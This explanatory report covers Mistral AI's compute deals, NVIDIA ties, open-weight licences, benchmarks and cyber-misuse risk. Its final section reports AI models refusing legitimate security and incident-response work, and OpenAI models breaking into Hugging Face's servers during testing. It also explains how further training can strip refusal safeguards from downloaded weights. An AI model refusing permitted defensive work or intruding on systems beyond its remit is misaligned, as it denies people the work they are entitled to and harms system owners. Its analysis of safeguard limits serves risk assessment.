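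Microsoft became the largest known customer on 21 July 2026. Under a multibillion-dollar agreement, Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, according to the companies' joint release, carried by AAP. Microsoft will use the capacity for its own AI development and cloud services, and its Azure customers will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres. The companies have not published the exact price or the amount of power involved. A contract with a customer as rich as Microsoft makes it easier to borrow, and Mistral said the deal gave it "greater visibility to speed up the financing" of Mistral Compute, according to New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026).

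Three weeks later, Mistral introduced European Compute Units. Customers commit money now and receive computing capacity over several years, which they can use for any of Mistral's computing products (Mistral AI, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). The first buyers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the state-owned financial institution Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping group CMA CGM. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have committed for about five years with no early exit. The size of their orders is not public, and the 1 GW in the title is the target for Mistral's whole network.

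Stanciuc points out that ASML is also a Mistral shareholder, so its order is weaker evidence of demand in the open market. The same is true of Microsoft, which bought convertible bonds from Mistral in 2024, and to some extent of Caisse des Dépôts. Caisse des Dépôts co-owns Bpifrance, which is a Mistral shareholder, one of the lenders for Bruyères and a partner at Fouju. Still, these customers have promised to pay for computing, and five years is a long commitment to make merely as a favour to a company one has invested in.

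### Does NVIDIA's money come back as chip orders?

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. This makes the supplier's sales look stronger than they would without its own money. Critics have mostly accused NVIDIA of this over its far larger American deals, such as its 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Its relationship with Mistral is similar, because NVIDIA has invested in the company and Mistral buys NVIDIA chips for its data centres.

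The March 2026 loan is the best-documented purchase:

$830 million ÷ 13,800 GPUs ≈ $60,000 per GPU

€722 million ÷ 13,800 GPUs ≈ €52,000 per GPU

The chips themselves probably cost somewhat less than the loan, since it also covers installation and running costs. NVIDIA was not a lender. It can have invested at most about €0.4 billion in Series C, six months earlier, which is 55% of the loan. If the seven smaller investors in that round, including NVIDIA, had paid equal amounts, NVIDIA would have invested €57 million, or 8% of the loan.

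NVIDIA's Series C investment therefore cannot have paid for all these GPUs, and the known lenders are banks, which had their own reasons to check that the project could repay them. Some of NVIDIA's money could still have come back to it through GPU purchases, because banks rarely finance the whole cost of a project and lend more readily to a company that has just raised €1.7 billion. Shareholders' money could have gone towards the rest of the Bruyères site, the earlier GB200s or later orders. At €52,000 per GPU, €0.4 billion would buy about 7,600 GPUs, and €57 million about 1,100.

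The amounts NVIDIA invested in Series B and Series D are also undisclosed, as is its investment in Campus IA, where it could end up owning part of the landlord, holding shares in the tenant and supplying the chips. NVIDIA could also take on some of the loan's risk without lending money, such as by guaranteeing repayment or agreeing to buy back the GPUs. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but the loan terms are private.

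Some of NVIDIA's investment almost certainly returns to it as revenue, because Mistral spends heavily on NVIDIA hardware. But the investment probably does more to keep Mistral close as a partner than to inflate NVIDIA's sales. The stronger claim that NVIDIA is paying for demand that would not otherwise exist does not fit the numbers, since ASML alone invested about three times the most NVIDIA could have invested in Series C. NVIDIA also has little need to prop up sales to Mistral, since the entire loan equals about 1.2% of NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

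### How much of the system Mistral controls

Mistral sells its data centres as "sovereign", meaning customers keep control of their AI. In its Series D announcement, the company divided this control into four parts, none of which concerns where the chips come from: data that stays within the organisation, models the customer can change, private and predictable computing, and systems the customer can audit.

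Mistral's claim about data is fairly strong. Most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, and those who use Mistral's service can choose to have their data processed in Europe. However, Mistral allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors, which may take place outside the chosen region. Customers have even more control over open-weight models, because they can keep using weights they have downloaded whatever happens to Mistral. The platform also runs other companies' models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

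Mistral, the operator, is French and says its founders control it. For a European bank or ministry, this is the clearest difference from renting computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can oblige companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data they store abroad, and using a European operator reduces that risk. Mistral's agreement with Microsoft weakens this advantage for customers who reach its machines through Azure, because they are again dealing with an American company. The analyst Nick Patience asked whether the deal offered "Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?", and his *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties* (2026) suggests that it is as much about capacity and choice as about sovereignty.

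The chips are designed in America and made in Taiwan. NVIDIA plans to have Vera Rubin racks built in the Czech Republic and finished at Bull's factory in Angers, in western France, but this would move only the assembly to Europe. Most AI software for these GPUs relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so Mistral would have to adapt and retest much of its code if it changed supplier. Mistral's joint engineering project with NVIDIA adds to this dependence because it uses several more of NVIDIA's software libraries.

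American export law applies to these chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and a French company buys them. If Washington stopped sales to France, the GPUs at Bruyères would keep working, though repairs and software updates could become difficult. Mistral would be unable to expand, and it still has about 95% of its 2030 target to build. The risk is no longer purely theoretical. Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that in June 2026 the United States had paused foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, which made technological independence a more urgent issue in Europe.

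Critics can therefore say that Mistral has replaced American hosting companies but still depends on NVIDIA, its most important American supplier. When Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, praised Mistral Compute, he said that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe." Mistral Compute cannot meet that standard because it runs on NVIDIA chips.

Mistral argues that owning data centres is valuable even if another company makes the chips. Mensch argues that an AI provider needs "to own the full stack" to serve businesses, and Lacroix says that owning capacity secures it for Mistral and its customers when computing is scarce. Mistral also made an economic case in July 2026, when it urged France to reserve cheap electricity for European AI firms. It argued that American companies could otherwise buy the power and sell it back to Europe as far more expensive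 AI services (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*).

La Clé Publique takes a similar view. It accepts that the most critical component remains American, but argues that sovereignty means having enough capacity and alternatives to be able to choose, and does not require making every transistor at home. This is a reasonable standard, and Mistral meets it for everything except the chips, for which it has no alternative supplier. American cloud companies mostly offer the same NVIDIA GPUs, so a customer who moves from them to Mistral stops depending on an American cloud company without taking on a new dependence.

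Mistral has taken only small steps towards other chip makers. Since 2025 it has used processors from Cerebras, another American company, to speed up answers in its chatbot. AMD (2026) offers Mistral models on its Instinct GPUs, which helps customers who want to run them without NVIDIA but does not reduce the use of NVIDIA chips in Mistral's data centres. Samsung, which led the Series D, also makes chips, and PhoneArena (2026) reported that Mensch had visited one of its semiconductor sites to discuss AI memory. GPUs need memory, but it cannot replace them. In the partnership that Samsung (2026) announced in September, Samsung is the customer and uses Mistral's models in its chip business. Mistral has not announced an order for another company's chips to train its models.

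## What the ties have meant for Mistral's release of open weights

Mistral published open weights before NVIDIA became a shareholder, and afterwards it kept some of its best models closed or restricted. Its licences seem to follow its own commercial plans more than NVIDIA's involvement. Most companies may use its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, for free, but anyone who wants to sell access to it needs Mistral's permission.

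### Mistral's licences since 2023

Most of the dates below come from Mistral's *Changelog*. The last column leaves out the sale of chips.

| Model | Date | Licence | NVIDIA's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | Proprietary | None |
| Mistral NeMo | 18 July 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Trained it with Mistral |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Mistral Research License | None |
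| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Proprietary | None |
| Mistral 3 (Large 3 and nine small models) | 2 December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Tuned the models for its chips |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Offers it on its own platform |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | Modified MIT | None |
| Mistral Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Offers hosted access |

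In July 2024 Mistral released two models with downloadable weights, six days apart and on different terms. Anyone could use NeMo, which it had built with NVIDIA, for any purpose. The licence for Large 2, Mistral's own flagship with 123 billion parameters, allowed only research and non-commercial use. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that companies could use the model commercially through Mistral's paid programming interface (API). Under the research licence, anyone given a copy of the model by someone else still had to get the right to use it from Mistral.

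NVIDIA had a use for NeMo's freer licence and may have asked for it. On the day Large 2 came out, NVIDIA began training Minitron, its own smaller version of NeMo. A research-only licence would have stopped it from offering Minitron for commercial use.

But Mistral was giving away small models anyway. Two days before NeMo, it released Codestral Mamba and Mathstral, two 7-billion-parameter models for programming and mathematics, also under Apache 2.0 and without any known help from NVIDIA. Nor did it reserve that licence for small models. In April 2024 it had used Apache 2.0 for Mixtral 8x22B, which at 141 billion parameters was larger than Large 2. Mistral most likely withheld the licence from Large 2 because that was the main product it was selling at the time. The terms of the NeMo agreement are not public, so it is possible that NVIDIA insisted on Apache 2.0 and that Mistral would have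 chosen it anyway.

Mistral did not become steadily more open after NVIDIA invested. It released the weights of Large 2 a month after the Series B but kept Medium 3 closed the following year. In December 2025, it released all the Mistral 3 models, including the flagship, under Apache 2.0 (Mistral, 2025). NVIDIA tuned Large 3 for its chips, but NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* describes the model as "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". By then, Chinese developers were giving away strong models, which probably put more pressure on Mistral than any shareholder did.

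Even Mistral's Apache releases are only partly open, because the company does not publish its training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, titled its assessment of Mistral 3 "A Heavyweight Model, Lightweight on Openness".

### What the Large 4 licence allows

Large 4's licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive open-source licence. Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) goes through its terms:

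- Anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, commercially or not. Those who pass on the weights must include the licence notice.
- A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.
- Model as a service means that outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data.
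- Two activities do not count as model as a service: building the model into particular functions of a product, and merely forwarding requests to a model that somebody else runs.

A bank could install Large 4 on its own servers so that staff can search internal documents, without paying Mistral or asking its permission. It could also train the model on its own files.

A software company that sells an accounting program can also use Large 4 for free to draft payment reminders. The customer clicks a button, the program writes the prompt, and the model does one job. If the company adds a chat window where customers can type anything, it is less clear whether the use is still free, because customers then control much of the input and the licence does not define how much control is "meaningful". Cornelißen advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first.

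Any cloud host, however small, needs a separate licence to sell access to Large 4 by the token. Read literally, the clause also covers the host's other commercial uses of the model, since it applies to "any commercial use" by a company in that business. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is more lenient towards small hosts, requiring a separate agreement only above $20 million in group revenue, though it requires very large products to display the model's name.

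| Use | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) | Research licence (Large 2) | Large 4's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assistant | Free | Separate licence | Free |
| Model inside a software product | Free | Separate licence | Free if customers cannot prompt the model freely |
| Cloud host selling access | Free | Separate licence | Separate licence |

Large 4's licence is therefore much less restrictive than Large 2's and somewhat more restrictive than Large 3's. Dotson's *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the model "ML4 OSS", where OSS is short for open-source software. The model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on particular kinds of business.

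The clause also applies to NVIDIA. Cornelißen found Large 4 available on OpenRouter, on Microsoft Foundry and as an NVIDIA endpoint. OpenRouter mostly forwards requests, which the licence permits. Microsoft and NVIDIA presumably have agreements with Mistral, but the terms are not public.

### Does Mistral's hosting business explain the clause?

The license clause that lets Mistral turn away a rival host or charge it a fee is probably meant to protect Mistral's own prices for Large 4, although this is an inference, since Mistral is not known to have given a reason. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for the model. Under Apache 2.0, a rival host could undercut those prices because it would not have to recover the cost of training the model.

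The timing is also consistent with this. When Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, the company was still installing GPUs at its first data centre and had no outside customers there. By August 2026, it was selling regional endpoints and priority access, and had far more computing capacity to fill.

However, Mistral used the licence for Large 2 to protect its paid service long before it had data centres. It may also want fees from the big cloud companies. Raconteur points out that Mistral distributes its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon while urging Europeans to move their AI work away from American infrastructure. Mistral sells hosted access to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3, although its own licence stops others from freely selling such access to Large 4.

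### What NVIDIA gains from open weights

NVIDIA earns most of its money from hardware, so it can profit from models that other companies give away. The argument is that each release should raise demand for NVIDIA's chips, because anyone who downloads the weights needs chips to run them and developers tune open models for NVIDIA's chips first.

Large 4 certainly needs a lot of it. The standard version takes eight B300 GPUs, and the compressed NVFP4 version takes four GB300s, according to Cornelißen. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives four B200s or B300s for the compressed version. Both can be right:

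1.05 trillion parameters × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 590 GB

Four B200s have about 720 GB of memory, and four GB300s have more than 1,100 GB. The real file will be somewhat larger than 590 GB if some parts of the model keep a higher precision, as they do in Large 3.

Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per GB300 for its data centre, including installation. At that price, the smallest machine that can run Large 4 would cost around $240,000, whereas NeMo, released in 2024, could run on a single gaming card. A company that wants its own copy of Mistral's best open model now has to spend far more on hardware than it would have in 2024, and most of that money is likely to go to NVIDIA.

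Not all of this demand is new, because closed laboratories buy NVIDIA chips too. If a company drops ChatGPT and installs Large 4, OpenAI needs a little less hardware and the company needs more. NVIDIA can still gain from the switch, because some closed models run partly or wholly on other chips. Google uses its own processors for Gemini, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA's. Private servers also tend to sit idle at night and at weekends, while a large host can share its machines among thousands of customers, so the same work takes more hardware when companies run it privately. A company could instead spend the $240,000 on about 114 billion output tokens from Mistral. Anyone who buys the server for a lighter workload than that is paying for control, and NVIDIA makes the sale even though the server may be idle much of the time.

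The claim about tuning is also correct, but the tuning only gives NVIDIA a head start. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* notes that it let customers use Mistral 3 on NVIDIA hardware from the day of release. Large 4 likewise came with a compressed version for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. However, the weights themselves are not tied to one manufacturer. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as a B300, so eight of them could hold Large 4, given suitable software. Rival companies have already adapted earlier Mistral models to their own chips. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists only NVIDIA GPUs as supported hardware, but NVIDIA would be unlikely to list AMD's in any case.

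Mistral released Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B before NVIDIA was named as an investor, which is evidence against the claim that NVIDIA's money made Mistral open. NVIDIA may still gain from open weights, and Mistral's openness may even have helped attract NVIDIA, which also gives away its own Nemotron models.

NVIDIA would probably have preferred Apache 2.0 for Large 4, because more hosts would mean more potential buyers of GPUs. Mistral added the restriction anyway, but this is only weak evidence that it makes these decisions itself, because the restriction costs NVIDIA little. Mistral's own service runs on NVIDIA GPUs, whereas an independent host might have bought from AMD.

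Mistral has its own reasons for publishing weights. Mensch says open source keeps the best AI from being "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". Stock gave a more commercial reason in Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026): customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry that a supplier could cut off their access to a closed model, as happened with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, and published weights avoid that risk.

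### How Large 4 compares with other models

Large 4 is competitive with the best open models at programming, but behind them overall. It is far behind the best closed models. These figures date from the end of October 2026:

| Test | Large 4 | Strongest other open model listed | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
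| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming in a terminal) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of finished code) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | – |

Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Its leads on the two coding tests are too small to be strong evidence, but a blind comparison by the data company Surge provides stronger evidence. Graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts and to DeepSeek's on 56%, though they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, Large 4 tied with GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

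That index gives a less flattering picture of the progress since the preview. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks, and its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%. Yet its score on the whole index went from 49.8% to 48%. The preview figure was the plain average of three tests. If the final one is too, the average on the other two must have fallen:

Preview: (61.7 + 59.4) ÷ 2 ≈ 60.6%

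Final: (3 × 48 − 41) ÷ 2 = 51.5%

The model probably did not get that much worse. Artificial Analysis measured the preview privately before launching the new version of its tests, so the two scores may not be comparable. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that the revised tests expose gaps in the model's programming.

Stock's claim that Large 4 is the best open model for cybersecurity is harder to defend. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro rank above it in Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index.

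Large 4 may have led open models on Terminal-Bench for less than a week. Moonshot had announced another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for release by 4 November, with a score of 67%. Developers of closed models also released stronger ones in November, so the gap between the best open and closed models has widened. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* still lists Large 4 as Mistral's most capable model.

### Mistral's warning about misuse

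When Mistral published the weights, it warned that Large 4 might make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, a risk it had noticed during the preview. Antipov's *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026) reports that the model refused to attack live targets in the requests Mistral monitored. Mistral promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months.

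Mistral also measured how often open models refuse harmful hacking-related requests, using prompts from three public test sets. Large 4 refused 96.6% on average, up from 95% for the preview. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

This is a good result, but about one harmful request in 30 still got through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one answer:

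1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%

Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker would also choose prompts more cleverly than a public test set does.

The weights themselves create a bigger problem, because Mistral cannot control a copy once someone has downloaded it. When Mistral hosts the model, it can filter requests, block an account or quickly replace the model. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's computer with no connection to Mistral. Its owner gets better safeguards only by downloading a new version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The owner can also remove safeguards, because the model learned in training to refuse requests and a modest amount of further training can undo that. The licence allows further training but does not make attacks legal, and it will not stop someone who is already planning a crime.

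For the same reason, Mistral's checks on who gets its less restricted models offer limited protection. During the preview, Mistral gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". It is now preparing a variant for approved companies, which may use it only on systems they own or whose owners have explicitly consented. Others can try to make something similar from the public weights, but they would lack whatever extra training Mistral gave the variant.

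Mistral argues for publishing anyway because defenders need a model that won't refuse security work. Before fixing a security flaw, they often have to prove that it can be exploited, which looks much like an attack. Mistral reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one such test because they refused to take part. Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into its servers during testing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the response work and that Hugging Face's team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

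Attackers can use the same abilities, so the need for defence does not settle whether Mistral should have published the weights. A stronger argument in Mistral's favour is that attackers already had alternatives. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and another DeepSeek model refused far fewer harmful requests. Publishing Large 4 therefore probably added little to what attackers could do in October 2026. That argument would not hold for a model that led the field in cybersecurity, which Mistral is trying to build.
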